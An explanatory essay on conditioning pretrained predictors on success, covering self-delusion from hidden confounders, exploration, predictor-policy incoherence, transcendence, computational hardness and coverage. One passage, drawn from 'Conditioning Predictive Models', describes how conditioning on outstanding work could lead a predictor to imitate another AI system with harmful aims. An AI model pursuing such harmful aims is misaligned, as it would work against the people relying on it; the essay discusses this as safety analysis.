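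This remedy can yield only a tiny improvement. If one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and past players chose them equally often, conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Stricter criteria for success can do better, up to a point. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options, of which one reliably yielded about 0.9 and the rest averaged 0.5 with wide swings. Counting only high payoffs as successes singled out the reliable option more sharply than the straight-line rule did. But when the threshold was too high, conditioning favoured the volatile options and lowered the average payoff.

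### The prize and the frog

Russo's guarantee assumes that the recorded actions depended only on what the record shows. Human records often violate this assumption, because people act on things they have seen, heard or remembered but did not write down.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) isolates the resulting error in a two-box puzzle. One box contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The record lists which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

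A predictor fitted to this record is faultless at forecasting the expert. It gives each box a probability of one half before the expert acts. When the expert opens box 1, the predictor is certain there is a prize, and there is one.

Suppose a program uses the predictor to choose. The predictor gives each box a probability of one half, so the program picks one at random, say box 1, and adds this choice to the sequence. The result is identical to a sequence in which the expert opened box 1, so the predictor again gives the prize a probability of 1. But the random draw was unrelated to the prize's location, so the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues use the term self-delusion for this error, in which a model's own action is counted as evidence about a hidden fact.

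In symbols, let θ be the location of the prize and a the box opened. Ordinary conditioning gives

P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a) = 1

The error is in the factor P(θ | a). It is correct for the expert, whose choice depended on θ, but not for a box chosen at random. The right calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(a), which sets the action from outside and so carries no evidence about its usual causes. The probability of each location then stays where it was:

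P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = 1/2

If a model opens the box and finds a frog, the frog is still evidence about θ. The model can therefore learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

The remedies for luck don't help here. Conditioning on success changes nothing, because every recorded attempt succeeded. Holding the dynamics fixed also fails if we estimate them from the record, where opening either box always produces a prize. A perfect copy of the expert's recorded behaviour still succeeds only half the time.

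The damage can build up over a longer task. Ortega and colleagues modelled an expert playing five slot machines. One machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A model that copies the expert has to infer which machine is best.

Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss divides the odds that machine 3 is the best one, relative to any other machine, by three. But if the model counts its own choice as if the expert had made it, that choice multiplies the same odds by six. Together, the two updates double the odds on a machine that has just lost, which is why the model gets stuck. In one of the 20-round runs, the model played machine 3 in 19 rounds and won only 5 of the 20. Two of the three runs that conditioned on past actions settled mainly on a wrong machine, whereas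 all three that treated them as interventions moved towards the best one. These six short runs are only an illustration.

Conventional control methods happen to avoid this error. As Ortega and colleagues point out, engineers usually leave the controller out of the probabilistic model, so its actions aren't random variables that could carry evidence. Control as inference puts the actions inside the model, which makes self-delusion possible.

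### Why records alone can't correct the error

A predictor must know what causes what to calculate the effects of its own actions as interventions. Even a very good predictor may be unable to learn this from records alone, because different causal structures can produce identical records.

Suppose a game show host waits for the contestant to pick a box and then puts the prize in it. The record would match the expert's, with each box opened half the time and a prize found every time. But here choosing a box causes the prize to be in it, so P(prize | do(a)) is 1. Fitting a predictor to either record would give the same predictor, which would be right to expect a prize under do(a) in the host's case but wrong in the expert's. More records of the same kind can't show which case applies. That requires knowing the causal structure or experimenting with the boxes.

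Ortega and colleagues extend the objection to planning methods that condition on a goal. They argue that choosing the goal is itself an action, so conditioning on it can lead to false conclusions about hidden facts.

Suppose, in a variation on the puzzle, that the prize is in box 1 on nine days out of ten, where it is worth 1, and in box 2 on the remaining day, where it is worth 2. The expert still knows where it is. If a user asks for a return of 2, the model opens box 2 every time, because everyone in the record who earned 2 had opened it. The model also infers that the prize is in box 2. But the request doesn't affect where the prize is, so the model averages 0.2, while always opening box 1 would average 0.9.

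Language models can make the same error, because their training text is full of statements by people who had reasons to make them. A restaurant worker who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has probably read the menu. A model without access to the menu may generate the same sentence because it is common, and then continue the conversation as though someone who knew the menu had written it. Ortega and colleagues treat the user's words as observations and the model's own earlier words as interventions, but a standard language model receives both as text and counts both as evidence in the same way.

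The error disappears if no unrecorded fact (a hidden confounder) influences both the action and the outcome. If the boxes were glass and the record showed their contents, conditioning and intervening would give the same answer. The error is also small when the observations reveal almost everything that guided the expert. Pasting the menu into the conversation has this effect, because the model's own sentence then adds no information about the food.

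When the hidden facts are never revealed, Ortega and colleagues' solution is to have the expert show what they would have done in situations that the model's actions created. A fixed dataset can't provide this. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described learning from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem, and argued that it would require assumptions about what the confounders are.

### Uncertainty about how the world works

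Treating actions as interventions prevents false learning, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment also needs to seek out information. In the slot machine example, the corrected model does this by Thompson sampling. In each round, it draws a hypothesis about which machine is best from its current probabilities and acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. It therefore keeps trying any machine that still has a reasonable chance of being the best.

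O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that the usual form of control as inference has no mechanism for valuing what an action would reveal. Their simplest example is a player with many buttons, say 100. Button 1 gives a reward of 1, and 98 others give very slightly less. Button 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. A player who expects to press many times should try button 2 once. At worst, the player earns 3 less than by pressing button 1, and at best, the player earns an extra 1 on every later press.

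Control as inference, as they present it, replaces each uncertain reward with its average before applying the exponential. Button 2's average is 0, so its weight is exp(0), or 1, while each of the other 99 buttons has a weight of about 2.7. The policy therefore presses button 2 about once in 270 tries. If we multiply the rewards by five to make the policy less random, the rate falls to about once in 15,000. A single press would reveal which kind of button button 2 is, but the calculation gives that information no value.

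Their remedy, K-learning, exponentiates the rewards before averaging over what the player doesn't know. Button 2's weight becomes the average of exp(2) and exp(−2), which is about 3.8, more than any other button's. With the rewards multiplied by five, the policy presses that button 43% of the time.

The same kind of calculation made the ferry look attractive. It was a mistake there because the ferry's luck is random each day, so a courier who counts on good luck is worse off nine days out of ten. The button's behaviour is fixed, so one disappointing press is enough to learn what it does. A good policy should average over the first kind of uncertainty and investigate the second, but a probability of 50% alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

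O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested a larger problem, DeepSea, a square grid where the only rewarding cell lies at the end of an unbroken series of moves to the right, each with a small penalty. Random play on a grid of width 20 would find it about once in a million attempts. Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm based on control as inference, did not. The pattern was the same with small neural networks. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms based on control as inference can perform extremely well when exploration isn't the main difficulty.

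Expert records can make this problem worse for a pretrained predictor. An expert who already knows where the prize is never opens a box to find out, so the records contain no examples of investigating. If the predictor gives investigating zero probability, conditioning on success can't make it more common.

### Where the practical reading survives

None of this affects the formal reading. The practical reading applies best to tasks such as a self-contained mathematics problem with an answer that a program can check. The model writes the whole solution, so no chance events occur between its words. Success is a yes-or-no event and is what the user wants, and the problem statement contains all the facts the model needs. If the successful examples are the model's own attempts, nobody's private knowledge guided them. Russo also shows that when the dynamics are deterministic, as they are here,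 a model that closely imitates the successful attempts has a success rate close to that of exact conditioning.

Conditioning on good outcomes is much less suitable for negotiating a contract. The other party's replies depend partly on chance, and the negotiators in the record knew their own budgets and had talked to their clients. A model conditioned on good outcomes may copy a bold opening offer that worked because the negotiator knew the other side was desperate.

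The chess example from the beginning lies between these cases. If the players who sacrificed the bishop were no stronger than those who retreated it, and later play stays the same, conditioning raises White's chance of winning from 55% to about 57%. This is a real improvement, as Russo's theorem guarantees, though always sacrificing would give 75%. But if mostly strong players chose the sacrifice and the record omits their ratings, some of that 75% is due to their skill in later moves, and a weaker player who copies the sacrifice could do worse than by retreating.

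## Why a conditioned predictor expects its own later choices to be poor

Records can also make a good move look worse than it is. Suppose a bishop sacrifice in chess wins only if White follows it with three accurate moves, and most recorded players who tried it soon made a mistake. Few of them won, so conditioning on a win makes the sacrifice less probable. But the conditioned policy might well play all three moves, because at each later position it favours what the winners played from there.

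A conditioned predictor expects its own later choices to be poor because the backward messages assume that those choices follow the action prior. Karwowski and Douglas point out that conditioning therefore identifies which action leads to success if later choices follow the prior, while anyone who means to use the conditioned policy needs to know which action leads to success if later choices follow that policy. This mismatch, which Douglas and colleagues named "predictor-policy incoherence" (incoherence for short), doesn't depend on luck or hidden knowledge.

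### The three-card game

Douglas and colleagues illustrate incoherence with a three-round game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always score 1. If the first card is a heart, the player scores 1 with probability one half, whatever they choose afterwards. Every other sequence scores 0. The best strategy is therefore to play three diamonds.

Suppose a predictor learns from 800 games by players who chose every card at random. The players won 200 of the 400 games that began with a heart. They won 100 of the 400 that began with a diamond, each time by playing two more diamonds. Conditioning on a win leaves 300 games, of which 100 began with a diamond. The conditioned policy therefore opens with a diamond only one third of the time.

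Random players win a quarter of their games after a first diamond, as the predictor estimates. The conditioned policy would win every game from that position, because all the random players who won from there played two more diamonds. Its overall success rate is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2, or about 67%. This is much better than the random players' 37.5%, but a player who always opened with a diamond and then followed the same policy would win every time.

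The problem gets worse as the required sequence gets longer. If the game needed ten diamonds instead of three, a random player who opened with a diamond would win only one game in 512. The conditioned policy would open with a diamond in about one game in 257 and win barely half the time.

Levine's proof explains this result. It shows that, with deterministic dynamics and a uniform action prior, the conditioned policy is the best possible one for reward plus entropy. A first heart has a one-half chance of success, which corresponds to a reward of log(1/2), or −0.69, but it leaves the next two choices free, which adds 1.39 of entropy. The total is 0.69, compared with 0 for a first diamond, which has full reward but leaves no freedom. The policy plays hearts because the entropy gained exceeds the reward lost.

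Most real records come from people of varying skill. Suppose that 1% of the card players know the winning sequence and always play it, while the rest choose at random. Conditioning on a win now gives a first diamond a probability of 35%, hardly more than before. Only 2% of players who open with a diamond know the sequence, so the predictor still attributes that opening to a random player. As in self-delusion, the model's own action counts as evidence, here about who will make the later choices.

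### Coherence and optimality

Karwowski and Douglas give the example of a mountain race with deterministic dynamics. A runner chooses between a ridge trail and a forest trail, and each trail later forks. On the ridge, one fork leads quickly to the finish and the other ends in a chasm. Both forest forks reach the finish more slowly. A fast finish counts as a success with probability 1, a slow finish with probability 3/4 and the chasm with probability 0.

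If past runners chose at random, half of those on the ridge succeeded, compared with three quarters of those in the forest. The conditioned policy therefore takes the ridge with probability 0.4 and the forest with probability 0.6. Once on the ridge, it always takes the fork to the finish, because nobody succeeded by way of the chasm. So the policy takes the forest more often, even though it would succeed every time it took the ridge.

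To measure incoherence, Karwowski and Douglas compare a policy with the one its own future results would recommend. They write Q^π(s, a) for the logarithm of the probability of success after action a, if policy π makes all the later choices. The recommended policy is

π^δ(a | s) ∝ exp(Q^π(s, a)/δ)

where δ sets how strongly better results should attract probability. With δ = 1, each action's probability is proportional to its chance of success. As δ approaches zero, only the best actions remain. The incoherence of π is then the KL divergence between the two policies, measured over complete trajectories:

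κ_δ(π) = KL(π ‖ π^δ)

This equals the divergence at each decision, averaged over the situations that π reaches and summed over the steps. A policy is coherent if the result is zero.

In the mountain race, the conditioned policy succeeds with probability 1 on the ridge and 3/4 in the forest. With δ = 1, the recommended probability of taking the ridge is therefore 4/7 (about 0.57) instead of 0.4, and the incoherence is about 0.06. In the three-card game, the recommended probability of a first diamond is 2/3 instead of 1/3, and the incoherence is about 0.23.

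We can build a coherent policy by working backwards. The last choice doesn't depend on any later ones, so we settle it first, then use it to evaluate the choice before it, and so on. Karwowski and Douglas prove that this takes at most as many rounds as the task has steps. Here are the results for both games with δ = 1.

| Policy | Opens with a diamond | Wins the card game | Takes the ridge | Succeeds in the race |
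|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Conditioned on success | 33% | 67% | 40% | 85% |
| Coherent | 67% | 83% | 57% | 89% |
| Best possible | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The coherent policy still takes the forest trail 43% of the time, because with δ = 1 it only moderately prefers better actions. A smaller δ would bring it closer to the best policy.

Even a policy that always takes the action with the best prospects can be coherent without being optimal. For example, a runner might always take the forest trail because they would always take the chasm fork if they were on the ridge. This runner succeeds only three quarters of the time, but the policy's incoherence is zero because the measure includes only situations the policy reaches, and the runner never reaches the ridge.

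Douglas and colleagues' original definition didn't allow for this difference. It summed how much conditioning on success would change a policy across all situations. If a policy gives every action a nonzero probability, conditioning leaves it unchanged only when all the available actions are equally good, so the policy is already optimal. Karwowski and Douglas revised the definition partly to separate the two properties.

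### When the mismatch matters

Incoherence is most harmful when an action is good under the best later play but poor under the recorded later play. Karwowski and Douglas see the same pattern in the older puzzle of why common reinforcement learning algorithms that explore at random solve some tasks and fail at others. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) analyses this puzzle using a simple planner that tries every sequence of k actions, finishes each with m random playouts and compares the results. The "effective horizon" combines k and m into one measure of a task's difficulty. On 155 deterministic tasks, limits derived from this measure correlated closely with the performance of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

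In the three-card game, a planner that tries only the first card prefers a heart, because random play wins half the time after a heart and a quarter of the time after a diamond. If it tries the first two cards, opening with two diamonds only ties with opening with a heart. It has to try all three to find the best opening. If random play ranks the first actions correctly, looking one step ahead is enough. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) reports that the effective horizon is much shorter than the whole task in many benchmarks where reinforcement learning with neural networks succeeds, and that these methods rarely work when it is long.

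Karwowski and Douglas conjecture that such algorithms succeed when their two questions have the same answer, and so may be approximating naively conditioned policies. They leave the exact relationship to future work. A simpler explanation for the pattern is that an algorithm exploring at random can learn only from what it encounters in random play.

For a pretrained predictor, the baseline should be the behavior of the people in the records, who don't usually act at random. Suppose the card players choose their first card at random, but after a diamond they play each further diamond with probability p. An opening diamond then leads to a win with probability p², so the conditioned policy favors that opening if p is above about 71%. With p at 90%, it opens with a diamond 62% of the time. Records of competent people therefore reduce the harm from incoherence, and the random players in these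 examples are close to the worst case.

There is little experimental evidence on how large the effect is in practice. Douglas and colleagues trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and tested it against an opponent who moved at random. With a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5, the network averaged 0.57 when moving first and 0.33 when moving second. Conditioning on victory raised these scores to 0.71 and 0.62. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining shortfall came from incoherence, because the random opponent introduced luck and the network may also have made ordinary prediction errors.

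Karwowski and Douglas tested their theory only in toy environments, where they could compute the policies directly. They propose training Decision Transformers on games such as chess, with controlled data, to find out how incoherent real networks are. Douglas and colleagues speculate that incoherence might help explain why language models need careful prompting, but neither paper tested this.

### Limits set by the people in the data

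Conditioning on a player's skill instead of the result can reduce incoherence. If the card-game records label the 1% of players who know the winning sequence, conditioning on that label gives three diamonds every time. But this requires the data to include such players and some sign that identifies them.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues more generally that a user who can only ask for predictions about the present can't elicit a model's superhuman ability unless somebody in the present could plausibly perform at that level. Otherwise the most accurate prediction is an ordinary performance. For example, given a heading that promised a full solution to aligning AI systems with human intentions, GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists. When the heading presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote an introduction claiming to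 give a full solution. A document that claims to solve a problem is much easier to predict than one that solves it. GPT-3.5 had already been post-trained, so the example is only suggestive.

Conditioning on unprecedented success can also favour odd explanations over better actions. Suppose every honest player in a set of chess records wins half their games, while one player in 10,000 has opponents who lose on purpose. If we condition on a single win, the probability that the opponent lost on purpose is about 1 in 5,000. If we condition on 20 consecutive wins, it rises to 99%, because an honest player wins 20 in a row only about once in a million attempts. Players in fixed games don't need good moves, so a predictor conditioned on the longest winning streak would mostly produce ordinary moves.

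The main concern in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is a different explanation, that an AI system produced the successful output. An exceptionally strong chess game would probably have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. As AI systems improve, a model conditioned on outstanding work becomes more likely to predict the output of another AI system, which might have harmful aims. The paper concludes that conditioning can't safely elicit anything beyond what some conceivable human society could do. This limit applies to safety, since a predictor could still attempt to imitate a stronger system as well as its own ability allowed.

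### How a predictor can outperform its sources

Despite these limits, a predictor can sometimes do better than the best individual in its data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained transformers on online chess games after removing all players rated above a chosen cutoff. The training data included each game's moves and result, but no ratings. The transformers trained with cutoffs of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500, but the one trained with a cutoff of 1500 didn't surpass the players in its data.

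To get these results, Zhang and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature, which is unrelated to the reward temperature b. Lowering it shifts probability toward the predictor's most probable moves, which works like a majority vote among the recorded players. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and no more than 10% make any one mistake. A player chosen at random has a 40% chance of playing the best move, but a program that always picks the most common move will play it every time.

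Zhang and colleagues prove that a change of this kind is necessary in their setting, where every player is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any position. Without it, a perfect predictor's probabilities are the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected result is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best player's.

Voting works only if the players' errors differ. Zhang and colleagues found that moves in common positions varied less in the 1500 data than in the other two sets, which they think explains why the network trained on that data failed to improve on its sources. They also stress that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

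Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways a model could outperform its sources. They generated training text from simulated experts, each of whom knew part of a large network of invented facts. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right but made independent errors, low-temperature sampling gave more than 80% accuracy. At a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed near the experts' level.

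Voting is unreliable when experts share misconceptions, but a predictor can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. For example, if lawyers write most of the text about law, the most probable answer to a legal question will usually be a lawyer's answer. With enough specialists writing mostly about what they knew, the model answered almost every question correctly, even though each specialist knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

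Combining knowledge was harder. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required two facts, such as a person's country of birth and that country's capital, when no single expert knew both. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which answers were common. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact before answering. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover how models discover new skills.

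A predictor can be more competent than any one of its sources if the sources make different mistakes or know different things. But lowering the temperature doesn't correct incoherence, because the conditioned policy systematically undervalues the best opening. In the three-card game, choosing the conditioned policy's most probable action means always opening with a heart, which reduces the success rate from 67% to 50%. In the mountain race, it means always taking the forest trail, which reduces the success rate from 85% to 75%.

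## What it costs to compute the conditioned policy

Every conditioned policy so far came from counting recorded attempts or from working backwards through a task with a few choices. Neither method works for a language model, because there are far too many possible answers to list and nearly all of them appear in no record. The objection that inference is the hard part applies here, because computing the conditioned policy could take longer than any computer could run, even though the formula is one line of algebra.

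### What a next-step predictor leaves out

A next-step predictor gives p(next | past), so conditioning on something early in the sequence takes no extra computation. If chess records begin with the players' ratings, we can write a high rating at the top and read off the predicted next move. But success usually comes at the end of the sequence. The conditioned policy is then p(a | s) × β(s, a) / β(s), where the backward message β(s, a) is the chance of success after taking action a in state s, and β(s) is the chance of success from s before an action is chosen. The predictor directly gives only p(a | s). To compute the messages, we must add up the probabilities of all the continuations that succeed.

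Rejection sampling avoids the sum. The predictor generates complete attempts, and a program discards the failures and keeps the first success. The results follow the conditioned distribution exactly, and the method requires only a way to recognise success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is fewer than two when White wins 55% of games.

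Suppose a lock has 100 switches, each up or down, and only one setting opens it. A predictor fitted to random attempts assigns equal probability to the two positions of every switch. An attempt sampled from it succeeds with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰, so rejection sampling needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰ attempts on average. At a billion attempts per second, this would take about 40 trillion years.

With the backward messages, the same task takes 100 easy steps. After a correct start, the message for the right position of the next switch is positive and the message for the wrong position is zero, so we pick the position with the positive message. But a list of which messages are zero already specifies the combination. The messages are a value function, meaning a rule that gives the prospects of success from every situation, and computing that function is the difficult part.

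Some value functions are easy to compute even when success is very rare. Suppose the lock opens whenever at least 90 of its 100 switches are up. Random attempts succeed about once in 65 quadrillion tries. But the chance of success now depends only on how many switches we have set and how many of those are up. That gives 5,151 combinations, and a laptop can compute the value for all of them almost instantly. The amount of computation needed for conditioning therefore depends on whether the possible futures have a short summary, as well as on how rare success is.

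### The worst cases

Computer scientists have studied how hard this computation can get. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values to a logical formula's yes-or-no variables makes the formula true. Checking one assignment is quick, meaning that it takes polynomial time, or time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a quick method that works for every formula. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

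We can turn any Boolean formula into a conditioning problem by flipping a coin for each variable and counting the attempt as a success if the formula comes out true. Computing the exact probability of success would tell us whether the formula has a solution, which is the satisfiability problem. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in belief networks, a common kind of graphical model, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability.

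Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating conditional probabilities in belief networks to within any fixed error below one half is also NP-hard. Always answering 50% guarantees an error of at most one half, so no quick method can reliably improve on that unless satisfiability can also be solved quickly. The difficulty comes from conditioning on rare events. Estimating the unconditional probability of success to within a few percentage points is easy, because we can run a few thousand attempts and count the successes.

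Planning under uncertainty is probably harder still. Michael Littman, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk showed in 1998 that, for compactly described tasks, deciding whether some small loop-free plan succeeds with at least a given probability is complete for the class NP^PP. Both this problem and satisfiability involve a search, but a proposed assignment is easy to check, while checking a proposed plan requires counting the chance outcomes in which it works.

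These results concern inference in general, but *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves limits for next-step predictors themselves. It considers strings that consist of a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. A program can easily check whether a complete string is valid, but predicting the first symbol after the formula requires determining whether any solution starts with 1. Lin and colleagues convert any formula into a related one that always has a solution, but has one starting with 1 only if the original formula was satisfiable. A model that made this prediction correctly for every formula would therefore solve satisfiability.

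Lin and colleagues' theorem assumes that no programs of polynomial size can solve all NP-complete problems, which most researchers believe. Under this assumption, there is a distribution over strings for which relative string probabilities are easy to compute, but no next-step predictor can match that distribution if the predictor's size and running time grow only polynomially with string length. More data or training can't help, because the theorem covers every possible setting of the parameters. Such a predictor can't give positive probability to exactly the valid strings, and it can't approximate all the nonzero next-symbol probabilities to within any constant factor. Lin and colleagues also prove that a predictor that gives every valid string some probability will give some invalid string at least as much probability as a valid one, so a model's probabilities are an unreliable substitute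 for a checker.

One workaround is to let the model write hidden text before the visible string. Lin and colleagues show that this allows next-step models to generate distributions that they otherwise couldn't. For example, a model could choose an assignment in the hidden text and then write a formula that the assignment satisfies. But solving a formula that somebody else supplies may still require an amount of hidden text that grows faster than any polynomial in the formula's length.

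A hardness theorem rules out a method that stays quick on every instance as the instances grow, but there may still be quick methods for most of the instances that come up in practice. Engineers routinely solve satisfiability problems with many thousands of variables, because those formulas have structure that a solver can exploit. Lin and colleagues don't know whether their limits hold for most easily checked languages or only for specially constructed ones, and they connect this to questions about average difficulty that remain mostly open.

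The theorems rule out a fast conditioning step that works for every predictor and every goal. They don't show that predictors make poor agents, because the same limits apply to every kind of agent. A human planner or a system trained by reinforcement learning can't quickly solve all of these problems either.

### What "sufficiently good" assumes

Putting the success at the beginning of the document might avoid the search. If a document starts with the words "this attempt succeeded", and those words are always true in the training data, a next-step predictor can condition on success as it does on any earlier text. Conditioning then seems to take only as much computation as processing a short prompt.

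But this works only if the predictor is accurate after those words, and then its predictions already contain the value function. Dividing an action's probability after the words by its probability without them gives β(s, a) / β(s), which shows how good the action is relative to the others available in that state. In the chess example, conditioning on a win multiplied the sacrifice's probability by 1.36 and the retreat's by 0.91. The first factor is 1.5 times the second, which matches the moves' winning rates of 75% and 50%. For the 100-switch lock, an accurate predictor would give the correct position of the first switch with certainty, so the network must have either stored the combination or worked it out.

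A predictor that is accurate only on typical data may not have learned to compute the conditioned policy. Suppose one training document in a million describes a new lock and then gives the setting that opened it. If the network treats the switches as coin flips, it loses 100 bits on that document, which adds only 0.0001 bits to the average loss per document. The predictor would still look excellent overall, but the settings it gives after "this attempt succeeded" would be no better than chance.

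Whether pretrained predictors are latent agents depends on what "sufficiently good predictor" means. If the predictor must be accurate even when conditioned on a statement of success, conditioning takes little computation because the predictor already does the planning, and the claim is close to true by definition. If the predictor only has to be accurate on typical data, conditioning may leave all the planning still to be done, and the claim has no general guarantee.

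The order of the data often determines which case applies. A predictor can learn to complete "17 × 23 =" by multiplying, but completing "391 =" with two primes requires factoring, even though both lines record the same fact. A network can learn to do either with small numbers. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, multiplying is still easy, but no known method can factor the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A predictor could then complete nearly every line of the first kind correctly and fail on every line of the second kind.

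Real predictors fall somewhere in between, and the position varies by subject. A network that has seen many solved equations may learn a method that also works on new ones, so it can do some planning that no document in its data spelled out. We can't infer from low average loss how far this ability extends, so we have to test the predictor on the tasks we want it to succeed at.

### How training pays the cost

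In amortised inference, a network learns to output the answer directly, so conditioning can take little compute when somebody uses the model. The search still happens, but during training, and many later uses draw on the same computation.

Suppose a predictor succeeds at a type of task once in 1,000 attempts, so rejection sampling takes 1,000 attempts per success on average. Its developers could instead collect 200 successes, which takes about 200,000 attempts, and fine-tune the predictor on them. If it then succeeds half the time, each later success takes two attempts on average. After about 200 later successes, the developers have saved as many attempts as they used to collect the training data (ignoring the compute used for fine-tuning).

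Millidge and colleagues use this difference to classify control algorithms. Most planning algorithms are iterative, since they run a new search for each situation. Most algorithms that learn a policy or a value function are amortised. For example, Q-learning amortises the backward messages by training a network to output Q(s, a). After each recorded step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards the immediate reward plus the network's estimate for the next situation. Over many updates, information about success spreads from the end of the task back to the beginning, and the algorithm never adds up complete trajectories.

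They also suggest combining the two methods, so that an amortised policy could supply the first guess and an iterative planner could improve it only when that guess is likely to be poor. Karwowski and Douglas describe a similar trade-off between retraining a model and drawing many samples from it and keeping the best, since both can strengthen the preference for success.

Amortisation only helps when the situations have something in common. If the lock's combination changes every day and nothing visible predicts it, the result of one day's search doesn't help on the next, but a network might learn from past examples to read the combination off a label that encodes it. The network's answer is an approximation, so it can be wrong in unfamiliar situations where a fresh search would have been right.

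Pretraining on human writing amortises some of the searches that people carried out. A published proof may follow months of failed attempts that its author never wrote down. A predictor that learns to continue such proofs gets some of the benefit of that search without repeating it. This is probably the main reason conditioning a language model works as well as it does. It also suggests that the benefit should run out on problems unlike any that people have solved and written about.

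### Coverage

The computation needed for a particular predictor depends on its coverage, which is how much probability it already gives to the outputs we want. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) measure coverage with a coefficient, C, which is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the best policy to its probability under the original model. The best policy maximises reward with a KL penalty, as in the formula for reward fine-tuning. If we instead condition exactly on a yes-or-no success, the ratio is 1/p for every successful answer, where p is the original model's probability of success. C is then the average number of attempts that rejection sampling needs.

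Foster and colleagues ask whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid this cost. They study a simplified setting in which post-training can only reweight the original model's answers, using d features of each answer. The algorithm can draw samples from the original model or from any reweighted version of it. If b is the strength of the KL penalty and the rewards lie within a range of 1, any algorithm must in the worst case do one of two things. Either it asks for the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible answers, or it draws a number of samples of at least the order of

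min{exp(b²d/2), exp(1/(2b)), C}

The proof uses a case with one good answer among many bad ones. An algorithm can search through the possible reweightings, which takes exponentially long when there are many features, or it can draw about C answers from the original model to find the good one. With a weak penalty and enough features, the coverage coefficient C determines the minimum computation required, up to the exponential cap.

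Poor coverage mainly increases the computation needed, rather than the number of reward measurements. Foster and colleagues point to an earlier method that needs few measurements however poor the coverage is, but nobody knows how to run it in polynomial time. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, also needs few measurements, and the number of samples it draws is polynomial in C. It first picks a small, varied set of answers to score, then fits a reward estimate and uses rejection sampling to draw answers with high estimated reward. Even after training, the policy it returns needs on the order of C samples for each answer, up to logarithmic factors.

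Moving this computation into training, known as amortisation, may not be possible in the worst case. Foster and colleagues prove that, in their setting, no algorithm that explores only with reweighted models and returns one of them can both use few reward measurements and run in polynomial time.

Working one token (a word or part of a word) at a time can take much less computation. Foster and colleagues replace the coverage of whole answers with the coverage of single tokens, under the further assumption that a next-token model of a known form can represent the best policy. For the lock, this would mean a ratio of 2 at each switch instead of 2¹⁰⁰ for the whole setting. But the assumption can't hold for an arbitrary combination with a manageable number of features, because an algorithm could then find the combination in far fewer tries than any search needs. Here too, the reduction depends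 on the value function having a simple form.

### Whether pretraining produces coverage

The next question is whether ordinary next-token training gives a model good coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study this for best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N answers and a scoring program picks the best. They define a coverage profile,

Cov_N = P[π(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N]

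where π is a source of good answers, q is the trained model, and y is an answer drawn from π to a question x. It is the proportion of good answers that are at least N times less probable under the model than under their source. Chen and colleagues prove that the reward lost by drawing on the order of N samples, compared with the source, is roughly this proportion. Good coverage is therefore both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work.

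Low average loss guarantees much less. If K is the KL divergence between the source and the model over complete answers, the resulting bound requires about exp(K/ε) samples to keep the lost reward below ε. With K = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is about 5 × 10²¹ samples. K also tends to grow with the length of the answer, so the bound is almost useless for long answers.

Their main theorem is more encouraging. It shows that fitting a model by maximum likelihood, the usual objective for next-token prediction, can give good coverage even when the average loss is poor. Suppose an event occurs once in 10,000 cases and none of the 1,000 training records contains it. The fitted model gives it zero probability, so the KL divergence, and with it the average loss, is infinite. But the model covers everything else, so its coverage fails only when the event occurs, in 0.01% of cases.

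They tested this on a reasoning task about paths through graphs. The KL divergence kept falling during training, but coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N, coverage predicted best-of-N success better than KL divergence did. When they made the task longer, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to its length, while coverage stayed about the same. The task is small and artificial, but the results support the argument that average loss is the wrong way to judge whether a predictor is "sufficiently good".

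The theorem concerns how well a model covers its training data, and it assumes the model can represent the data's distribution. Chen and colleagues say there is little hope of covering a task unless the data covers it, so they assume the data contains good answers at some minimum rate. If one in ten answers in the data is correct, a model that covers the data well also covers correct answers well. If the data almost never contains a correct answer, the theorem gives no reason to expect one from the model.

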